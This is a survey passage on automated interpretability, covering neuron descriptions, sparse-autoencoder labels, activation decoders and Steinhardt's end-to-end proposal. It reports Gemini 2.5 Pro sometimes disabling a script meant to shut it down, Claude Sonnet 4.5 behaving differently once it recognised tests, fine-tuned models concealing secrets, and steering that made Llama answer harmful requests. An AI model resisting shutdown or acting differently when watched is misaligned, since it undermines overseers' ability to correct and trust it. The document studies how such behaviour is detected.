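A neuron's second-order effect mattered for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in the shared space described it well. The researchers approximated that direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases, chosen from either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote. With 128 phrases per neuron, CLIP's accuracy was close to the original. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) extends this approach to CLIP models with an older, non-transformer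 design by describing pairs of neurons and attention heads.

Many of the neurons were polysemantic. One had both "yacht" and "cabriolet" among its top words, and the images that affected it most showed boats as well as cars. Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to fool CLIP. They looked for words that shared neurons with a wrong answer, had a language model work those words into descriptions of the right object, and gave the descriptions to an image generator. CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 generated dog pictures as deer, compared with 6.3 for the best alternative method. On four other pairs of classes, the average was between 5 and 8. The attack did better than every alternative on all five pairs, which is evidence that the overlaps are real.

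The formula holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses any neuron that works by changing where a later head attends. Attribution graphs have the same limitation.

### A free describer and a fixed list

The system for comparing texts needs a capable language model because nobody can list in advance every way two sets might differ. The description "is a plot summary of a film" was useful because the researchers hadn't thought of it. TextSpan doesn't need a language model to write anything while it runs. It selects phrases by arithmetic on CLIP's vectors, which is possible only because CLIP represents images and text in the same space.

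Because TextSpan picks from a fixed list, it can't invent a false sentence, but it has to return something even when nothing on the list fits. For one head that seems to read letters, it also returned "Serendipitous discovery". Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that a head with no clear theme may have a role that the list doesn't cover, or may have a clear role only in combination with other heads. They had also tailored the list by asking ChatGPT, which wrote the first version, for more phrases of the kinds they had noticed in the results, such as colours and letters. People still had to name each head's role. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that TextSpan supplies phrases without a label for the concept they share, and proposes a score for how consistently a head's phrases fit a single concept.

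More recent work combines the two approaches. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, also compare sets of text, but start from a fixed list of about 61,500 labelled sparse-autoencoder features. They count how often each feature is active in each set, have a language model summarise the largest differences, then use another model call to check the summary against the texts. In comparisons of chatbot replies, this method found larger differences than language models did by reading the replies directly, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. The labels are machine-written, so the researchers had the 200 most relevant features relabelled to guard against bad labels.

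## Writing a description for every neuron in a language model

TextSpan matches components to phrases by arithmetic, but this doesn't work for an ordinary language model. To find out what a neuron responds to, someone has to read passages that activate it and work out what they have in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI gave this job to GPT-4, using it to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.

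### Explain, simulate and score

1. Show GPT-4 passages on which the neuron is most active, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description.
2. Give only the description to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token of some other passages, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the recorded activations. This is the explanation score.

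Suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to "days of the week", and the test passage has five tokens:

| | See | you | on | Wednesday | evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation $a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Predicted activation $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The true activations average 3 and the predictions average 2, so the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum (a-3)(s-2)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-3)^2 \sum (s-2)^2}} = \frac{60}{\sqrt{62 \times 80}} \approx 0.85$$

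The simulator missed the activity at "evening" but still scored well because it got the peak right. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predicting 5 instead of 10 for "Wednesday" would have produced the same score.

A stricter test, which takes a lot of compute, replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 runs and measures how much the model's output changes. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues found the correlation a reasonable substitute and mostly used that. They also confirmed that people tend to prefer descriptions with higher scores.

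Most neurons scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a reanalysis of the data, reports an average score of 0.15 and notes that human-written descriptions also scored low. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, but conceded that most of these were not very interesting.

For the bet on automated description, the trends in the scores matter more than the average. Scores rose slowly as the explainer, the model that writes the descriptions, became more capable, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. But Atkinson and Feucht report that scores "plummet" as the subject model, the one being described, gets larger. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Explainers must improve faster than subject models grow to keep up, and these experiments suggest that they were not doing so.

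Part of the difficulty came from choosing to describe single neurons. Bills and colleagues also started from random directions in a layer's activations, then repeatedly had GPT-4 describe each direction and adjusted it to fit the simulator's predictions. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the procedure optimised them for this score. Still, it suggests that some combinations of neurons are much easier to describe than single neurons.

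### Transluce's system for Llama

Transluce continued to describe individual neurons but improved the describer. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The team ran the model on a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web text, and kept each neuron's exemplars, the passages on which it was most active.

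Neurons in this model can have negative activations as well as positive ones, so each neuron got two sets of exemplars and two descriptions. The positive and negative sides are sometimes related. For example, one neuron's strongest positive activations were in passages mentioning the "eastern" Sierra and the "east coast", and its strongest negative activations were in passages about places around Seattle.

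The explainer receives 10 to 20 exemplars with the most active tokens highlighted. This format worked better than OpenAI's, which lists a number after every token. The explainer writes many candidate descriptions because their quality varies widely. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a candidate listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

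Scoring so many candidates with a large prompted model would have cost too much, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the simulator to predict activations from a description and a passage. This simulator scored each candidate on 25 passages that the explainer had not seen, 20 of them highly activating and five random.

Choi and colleagues also used these scores to choose training data for a better explainer. They had OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each side of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates for each side of every neuron, and the best one went into the published database. They also used some of those descriptions to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer, which is no larger than the subject model and scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini. They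 published GPT-4o-mini's descriptions because it was faster for them to run.

Sampling more candidate descriptions per neuron raised the scores along a predictable curve, but with quickly diminishing returns and a ceiling. Training the explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions raised that ceiling. An explainer without this training would need about 150 candidates per neuron to match what the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini achieved with 50. Steinhardt's argument depends on this kind of scaling, but what improves here is a score, and the value of improving it depends on what it measures.

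In the 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt called the descriptions "at or slightly above human quality". The evidence is a comparison on 100 random neurons. One of the paper's authors, who had scored best among four people in a trial, wrote about three descriptions for each neuron and could check their scores along the way. On fresh passages, the machine's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human's scored 0.55.

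The simulator had trained on descriptions similar to the machine's, which could have given the machine an advantage, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the machine did better on 65 neurons instead of 75. Its lead is probably real, but it had 25 attempts per neuron while the human had three. The test also measured only how well the descriptions predicted activations, and nobody asked readers which ones they found more informative.

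The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. At the human annotator's pace of 3.6 minutes per neuron, describing one side of every neuron would take more than 27,000 hours.

### Tracing the error about 9.11

Language models often rank 9.11 as greater than 9.9. Steinhardt's talk mentions a nearly identical error, with 9.8 in place of 9.9, as one of several puzzles that Transluce studied with Monitor, an interface built on the neuron descriptions. Monitor finds the neurons that influenced an answer and groups those with similar descriptions. For the decimal comparison, it found neurons tied to dates, and the date 9/11 comes after 9/9.

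Choi and colleagues also report "bible" neurons that are active on text with no biblical content. These neurons could mislead a model in the same way, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. In both cases the model would be comparing the numbers by the wrong rule, which is a more specific diagnosis than being bad at arithmetic.

Descriptions alone could not show that particular neurons caused a model's answer, because a search through nearly a million descriptions is likely to find some that fit any plausible explanation. But Monitor also lets a user edit a whole group of neurons, so a person can use the descriptions to choose which neurons to switch off, then ask the question again to see whether the answer changes.

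### Labels for millions of features

Since many neurons respond to several unrelated things, other researchers applied the same idea to the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label features from two open models, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. The Llama model read 40 short passages for each feature. Transluce later reused its pipeline in Predictive Concept Decoders. Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring the insides of models, has announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

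At this scale, OpenAI's way of scoring becomes the bottleneck. A sparse feature is inactive on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a description could tell active passages from inactive ones. They proposed several cheaper tests, and compared them with the ratings people gave to 81 descriptions:

| Score | Task | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
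|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens are the active ones | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | Say whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | Test whether the description makes active passages easier to predict | 0.34 | Not given |
| Embedding | Compare numerical summaries of description and passage | 0.32 | $50 |

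Fuzzing scores agree with human judgments better than simulation scores do, at less than a fifth of the cost. Scoring a million features by fuzzing would still cost about $6,800, more than 30 times the cost of writing the labels, although checking a label may be easier than finding one, as Steinhardt's plan requires.

Features scored significantly higher than neurons. A more capable explainer helped only up to a point, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored about the same as Llama's, and both models did about as well as a person. Labels based only on the passages with the strongest activations were specific but missed much of what activates the feature more weakly, while labels based on a wider range of passages covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. OpenAI and Transluce had both tested mostly on the strongest activations, and testing only on those hides a label's failure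 to cover the weaker ones.

### Descriptions that predict the wrong words

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined OpenAI's best results by sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had another model write sentences containing the words its description covers, and they searched a large collection of text for words on which the neuron was active.

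Only 64% of the words that should have activated the neurons, according to their descriptions, did so, and the descriptions covered 50% of the words that did activate them. One neuron was described as responding to days of the week, but it was active in a sentence about Wednesday and not in one about Thursday. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Huang and colleagues explain how a partly wrong description can get a high score. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" while GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five passages with strong activations and five random ones. The first five contain "2000", so the description predicts them well. The error shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the test will miss the error about 99.5% of the time, even though the description is wrong about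 half of the words it names.

Bills and colleagues had themselves noticed that descriptions tended to be broad, and had found a neuron for "don't stop". EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives a similar example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" can still get a high simulation score.

Transluce's test also used only five random passages, so it has the same weakness. Choi and colleagues concluded from early use of Monitor that they needed a score that penalised such errors. A better test would include near misses, such as "Thursday" or an ordinary "stop". Paulo and colleagues say their choice of inactive passages needs more work.

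### Whether the neuron matters

Even a description without such errors might be of a neuron that the model barely uses. Huang and colleagues tested for this with sentences such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, it should then answer 2001.

They found no task on which changing a single neuron had such an effect. Changing groups of neurons chosen by OpenAI's descriptions and scores had about the same effect as changing random neurons, except on tasks involving numbers. The effect was much larger when they chose neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words in the test sentences. In the first layer, a fifth of the neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the total effect.

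The result concerns only GPT-4's descriptions of a 2019 model, so Transluce's better descriptions might pass the same test. But it shows that the explanation score can't replace such a test. OpenAI had acknowledged that its method described only what activates a neuron. A neuron that is active on full stops, for example, might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or might help it count sentences.

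One response is to describe a neuron's effect on the output as well as what activates it. This can take little compute: multiplying the direction the neuron writes to the residual stream by the model's output matrix shows which tokens it promotes. Researchers can also raise the neuron's activation on a few inputs and record which tokens become more likely. Descriptions of activation and effect need different tests, because a good description of what activates a neuron may predict its effect badly.

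Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words to do with reputation but has no simple trigger. They score a description $z$ of an effect by asking a language model how much more probable the description seems after reading text generated with the intervention, $i$, than after reading ordinary text from the same model, $g$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid i)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid g)]$$

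Any intervention strong enough to make the model repeat one word is easy to describe, so the test compares interventions of equal strength. Two controls, an autoencoder with random weights and real features with shuffled descriptions, both scored lower than real features with their own descriptions. This is good evidence that the score measures something about the trained features. Without such a control, it is hard to know how high a score must be to mean anything.

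Features whose triggers were hard to describe had slightly better intervention scores on average. Some low scores in earlier work may therefore be due to describing what triggers a feature instead of how it affects the output. But the intervention test still depends on a second model, because a language model judges whether the text fits the description.

### Vague words and several meanings

Some descriptions are hard to test because they don't specify exactly which text should activate the neuron. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". A reader can't tell whether this includes all Italian food or only mozzarella and tomatoes. Others, such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", leave it unclear whether the neuron should be active on 1995.

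Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead of natural language, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later did for single weights. But people may find a program harder to read than a sentence, and readability is a large part of the argument for natural language.

A one-sentence description of a neuron with several meanings has to be either incomplete or vague. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes broad explanations, others split them into parts and group the parts into distinct meanings, and another revises each description after seeing the neuron's activations. This should make the descriptions more precise, though they still cover only what activates the neuron.

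### From a list of neurons to a computation

Transluce's database covers every MLP neuron in its subject model, while the indirect-object circuit covers one task in a much smaller model. They describe mostly different kinds of components. A complete list of neuron descriptions for GPT-2 small would cover the MLPs, which the circuit leaves unexplained, but none of the circuit's 26 attention heads.

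A list of neuron descriptions also leaves out how the neurons connect. Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions do not explain how a model produces later representations from earlier ones, and they propose using the descriptions as inputs to methods that would. OpenAI also notes that a description based on a correlation may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it does not identify the mechanism behind the neuron's activity.

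Even accurate neuron descriptions can omit a key part of a circuit. In OpenAI's sparse model, descriptions of the quotation-mark circuit's two neurons would show that the model detects opening marks and distinguishes double from single ones, but not that an attention head uses this information to choose the closing mark.

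## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

An activation decoder is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe in words what they contain. It is meant to show what the other model represents in one particular conversation, which a neuron's description can't do because it is the same for every text. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about the other model, such as what goal it has or what it assumes about the user. They published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

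Earlier methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, inserted activations into a copy of the model without further training and let the copy continue the text. This was unreliable because a model's first layer normally receives tokens, and activations from the middle of the network look quite different. Pan and colleagues therefore trained the copy to answer questions about activations. This training requires questions with known answers, but nobody has a list of what activations mean.

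### How a hidden instruction supplies the answer

Their solution was to give the subject model an instruction that affects its behaviour, then ask the decoder about that behaviour. One of their training examples works like this:

1. OpenAI's o1-preview writes an instruction to reply with "a brief sense of triumphant hubris". It also writes a message from a user who is hesitant about setting ambitious goals, and a boastful reply.
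2. o1-preview then writes questions and answers about the dialogue. One question is how the model will express itself when asked about past difficulties, and the answer is that it will describe them with an air of superiority and ease.
3. The subject model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, processes the instruction and the user's message. The researchers record its activations at layer 15, one for each token.
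4. They discard the activations for the instruction and keep those for the user's message.
5. They insert these activations into a second copy of Llama, at the point where tokens normally enter, and add the text of the question.
6. They adjust the second copy so that it gives the right answer a higher probability.

If $H$ stands for the inserted activations, $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $\phi$ for the decoder's weights, training looks for the $\phi$ that maximises

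$$\log p_\phi(a \mid H, q)$$

on average over all the examples. The subject model doesn't change.

Without step 4, the decoder could recover the words "triumphant hubris" from the activations at those words. The user's message contains nothing boastful, but attention heads have carried information from the instruction into its activations. Other examples include the activations for the instruction or the reply, so the decoder learns to handle those too. The full dataset has 16,732 examples, based on goals, personas and facts supplied in the prompt.

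The method assumes that the instruction took effect. Pan and colleagues had o1-preview write the replies because it followed the instructions better than Llama, the subject model, so some answers may describe behaviour that Llama would not have shown.

### Finding hidden personas and steering

In the main test, Llama followed a hidden prompt to play a particular person. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, and GPT-4 matched the decoder's answers to a list of 25 candidates who had not appeared in the training data. The decoder identified every persona on a mixed list of characters, politicians and scientists, and 92% on a list of scientists only. When GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including Llama's replies, instead of the decoder's answers, it scored 2.7 points lower on the mixed list and 18.7 points lower on the scientists. In one conversation, Llama played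 Claude Shannon and hinted that he was a codebreaker. GPT-4 couldn't distinguish Shannon from Alan Turing, but the decoder gave more specific information about Shannon.

Larger models did much better. A decoder with 1 billion parameters identified only 12% of the scientists, while one with 3 billion identified 88%. In OpenAI's study of neurons, by contrast, scores fell as the subject model grew. Here the decoder is a copy of the subject model, so both grow together.

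The decoder can also steer. A researcher chooses a question and the desired answer, such as "Is this biased?" and "No", and calculates which change to the activations would make the decoder more likely to give that answer:

$$\nabla_H \log p_\phi(a \mid H, q)$$

Pan and colleagues used this gradient to update the subject model's weights, so their steering is a form of fine-tuning rather than the addition of a direction. It reduced the share of sentence pairs in which Llama preferred the stereotyped version from 64.3% to 60.9%. The effect is small, but none of the four other methods they tried significantly improved both of their measures of bias. Steering Llama towards a rogue scientist or hacker had a much larger effect. Llama then gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful test requests, none of which it had answered when simply asked.

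Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may hallucinate, since nobody can look up what an activation contains. They argue that it couldn't steer so well if it hadn't learned the right concepts. That is reasonable evidence that the decoder has learned the concepts in general, but it doesn't show that its answer about any one activation is correct.

### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept the basic method but trained on a wider range of tasks. They supplemented Pan and colleagues' data with seven classification datasets, rewritten as yes-no questions such as whether a film review is positive. They also added a task that can use any text because it requires no labels. In this task, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Training an 8-billion-parameter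 model on the full set of about a million examples took only 10 GPU hours.

They also inserted activations differently. If $v$ is the activation and $h$ is the oracle's own residual stream at a placeholder token after its second layer, the new value is

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars denote a vector's length, so the formula rescales each activation to the length of $h$ before adding it. The oracle can then take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

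The hardest tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, while the oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. One group of subject models played the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it. The word was not in the prompt, so an oracle could find it only through what fine-tuning had changed. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. It also beat the earlier methods on models that concealed what they had learned about the user's gender.

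Methods that don't use the model's internals were stronger baselines. The best of them had the model complete a user message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of these three tasks.

In a fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues used models fine-tuned to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference. The oracle helped an auditing agent identify the subject of the bad advice about as well as a specialised method that needed tuning for each task.

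The Taboo result is better evidence than the persona test that decoders can find something that isn't in the input text, but 21% is low, and the conditions were favourable. Each model had been changed in one narrow way, and for the three secret-keeping tasks the researchers wrote two questions and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. They also had a copy of each model from before it acquired its secret, which an auditor of a commercial model may not have.

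The broader training data helped. Karvonen and colleagues compared four training mixtures on 12 combinations of model and test, and the full mixture scored best on ten. Adding the token-prediction task improved most scores even when they held the number of examples at 400,000, so the variety of the data mattered as well as the quantity.

### Right answers without the activations

A decoder is itself a language model, so it can answer correctly by using its own knowledge rather than the subject model's. Suppose someone asks for a country's currency and supplies activations from the phrase "the World Cup winner Italy". The decoder only has to recover the word "Italy", because it can supply "euro" from its own memory. The user then learns only what text the subject model was given.

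Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this explains the published results. They call information privileged if a researcher can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Pan and colleagues had used questions like the one about currency as a benchmark, on which their decoder averaged 70% and linear probes 38%. Li and colleagues repeated the test with an extra comparison, an ordinary copy of the model that received the original text instead of the activations:

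| Method | Input besides the question | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | Activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | Activations | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model | Original text | 64% | 68% |

The decoder did no better than a model that only read the text, so a high score on this benchmark can't show that a decoder has found privileged information.

Li and colleagues then checked whether activations contain enough of the text for this shortcut to work. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. It again averaged 64%. This shows that a decoder could succeed by recovering the input, but it doesn't show whether decoders actually do this.

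For a stricter test, the researchers trained the subject model on facts that the decoder had not seen in training. These came from PersonaQA, a dataset of biographies of fictional people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. The subject model then processed a person's name while the decoder answered questions about that person. When the attributes were ones a reader might guess from the name, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the subject model had learned. In a version with invented people and invented attributes, the decoder scored zero on all six attributes.

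They also reversed the setup and taught the invented facts only to the decoder. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, since the subject model had never learned them. The LatentQA decoder was right between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the decoder was still answering questions about the subject model from its own knowledge.

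The zeros are harder to interpret than the reversed test because the activations may not have contained the facts in a form that any method could easily extract. In a version of the dataset large enough to train linear probes, the probes were right only 18% to 38% of the time. Li and colleagues also tested only models with about 8 billion parameters. Still, Barez and colleagues call failures of this kind "severe and prevalent" in existing decoders.

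### The replies

Karvonen and colleagues had already responded to an earlier version of this objection. They built their own version of PersonaQA with 100 people and shuffled the attributes so that an oracle could not guess them from a name. Untrained copies of the open models answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and the fully trained oracles answered about 14%. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles had never encountered these people, so the improvement suggests that they extracted some of what the subject models had learned.

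They also pointed to a weakness in the test. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the fictional people but did little better than chance on yes-no versions of the same questions. A model that has learned a fact so superficially may hardly represent it in its activations.

This reply answers the claim that decoders reveal nothing beyond the input text, but it is little help to people who have to use a decoder, because only 14% of the answers are correct.

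*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) adds two more direct tests. One gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and checks whether its answer changes meaningfully. The paper's improved oracles did markedly better on this test. The other has the oracle explain why a model is about to abandon its current line of reasoning. Given activations from the last 50 tokens, the original oracle for Qwen3-8B averaged 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen3-8B itself when it read the full text. Given only the final token's activation, the oracle averaged 1.26, so researchers who supply too few activations can underestimate the method.

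Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't regard this as strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains, but they would be no better than a text-based monitor at catching bad behaviour.

A decoder can also fail to report a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with such blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle reports no hidden goal, that is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

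### Question wording and confident invention

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the oracles on a range of safety tasks. The researchers found some signal on tasks close to the training data but struggled to get much use out of the oracles on other tasks. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. Karvonen and colleagues had warned that this could happen because they had not trained their oracles to express uncertainty.

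Some of the poor results came from how researchers asked and scored the questions. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original Qwen oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Bauer and colleagues found that it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. When they compared the scores the oracle gave to "Yes" and "No" instead of using its answer, they could separate sycophantic from honest replies fairly well (0.83, where guessing gives 0.5). This measure also varied less than accuracy did when they reworded the question.

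The order of the options can also affect an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results, in case the oracle was biased toward the last option. Asking the question only once doesn't control for this possible bias.

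Asking the same question repeatedly helps with invented answers. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Requiring agreement filters out guesses that vary between samples, but it would not catch an error that the oracle makes every time, such as the answers that Li and colleagues traced to a decoder's own knowledge.

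### Better questions, and the difficulty of judging answers

Bauer and colleagues blame much of the vagueness on the original LatentQA dataset. They think many of its questions can't be answered from the activations, so training rewards the decoder for guessing. To get better questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a subject model's written reasoning in two and ask something about the second part. The answer had to be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly present in the model's activations at that point. For example, the model might already have chosen a method it hasn't mentioned yet.

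Replacing the old questions with these raised the score on AObench, Bauer and colleagues' collection of tests, from 0.244 to 0.310 (guessing scores zero). The score rose to 0.435 when they also used activations from five neighbouring layers, trained on text generated by the subject model and inserted the activations more strongly. The new oracles' answers were more specific and contained fewer invented details, but Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal. Oracles trained for particular tasks matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them. However, a probe can only answer the question it was trained on, so open-ended questions remain the best use for an oracle.

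These experiments also complicate the argument that decoders will improve with more data and computing power. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of Karvonen and colleagues' work, claims that oracles improve simply by training on more, and more varied, data. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle's error at predicting nearby tokens falls very predictably with scale. But they warn that the oracle may only be learning surface patterns in text, and that a lower error doesn't always make it better at answering questions.

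They also tried to train an oracle on rewards from a language model that judged its answers. This improved some scores and lowered others, because the judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria. Steinhardt's plan depends on claims being easier to check than to find, but in this experiment the checking was unreliable for open-ended claims about activations.

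Training a decoder on questions with known answers avoids the need for a judge, but it limits what the decoder can learn. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can train such decoders only where they already have some way of knowing what the activations contain, and must hope that the ability carries over to other cases. The paper's own method trains a decoder without known answers. Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders still answer questions, but must first pass the information through a short list of concepts.

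## Predictive Concept Decoders and the proposal for end-to-end interpretability

An activation decoder answers in words, but a user can't see which part of the activation led to the answer. Transluce's next system passes all of the decoder's information about the subject model through a list of concepts that a person can also read. Steinhardt explained the reasoning behind it in the December 2025 essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which also replied to two researchers with opposing plans for the field.

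### Pragmatic and ambitious plans

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choosing a "proxy task" that researchers can use to measure progress towards that goal on today's models. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and developing new ones only if those fail.

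The team drew this lesson partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but later concluded that it didn't know how much a better score mattered. It learned more by using them. For example, the team had predicted that a probe built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

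The plan's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers then subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites the same case as a reason to ground research in tasks linked to safety goals.

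Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning and change the prompt, without examining activations. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

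Google DeepMind still regards full reverse engineering as "one bet among several", but wants to judge it by what it achieves on tasks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work.

Steinhardt agrees with Nanda that research needs to be grounded in actual behaviour and data, but thinks the pragmatic plan gives too little weight to compositionality, the way a network builds complicated representations out of simpler ones. He credits the ambitious plan with giving compositionality due weight and with addressing the gap between what a model outputs and what happens inside it. However, he objects that the ambitious plan is a very indirect way to solve any particular problem and may be impossible.

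### Steinhardt's alternative

His own proposal has three steps:

1. Choose a task that an AI system can do well only if it has learned something important about the subject model's internal structure. Examples are predicting the results of interventions and finding the neurons that turn a given behaviour on or off.
2. Train an assistant on that task with a large amount of data.
3. Make what the assistant has learned available to people, either by building a bottleneck into it or by rewarding it for being understood.

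Steinhardt expects such an assistant to become superhuman at understanding the model it was trained on. He hopes this will satisfy both camps, since the assistant would have the complete understanding Gao wants and answer the kinds of practical questions Nanda cares about.

The first step is harder than it looks, because good predictions don't always require much understanding. On the indirect-object task, for example, a one-sentence rule predicts nearly all of GPT-2 small's choices without mentioning attention heads. Predicting the results of interventions is a better task, since a system trained only on the model's usual behaviour would often get them wrong. Transluce, however, trained its first system mainly to predict ordinary text.

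The third step changes the purpose of sparse features. Steinhardt values them because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition. A future bottleneck could therefore carry logical formulas instead of lists. Alternatively, training could reward an assistant for how well people perform with its help, using another language model in place of the people.

### The bitter lesson as an argument

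Steinhardt also writes that his approach fits the "bitter lesson" best, though he calls this a more aesthetic point. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes how critics have used the same lesson against interpretability. They argue that simple systems win when developers scale them up, so improvements that depend on detailed human knowledge of how a network works won't last. This objection doesn't seem to apply to an assistant that learns from data, because it can improve without a hand-built theory of the network.

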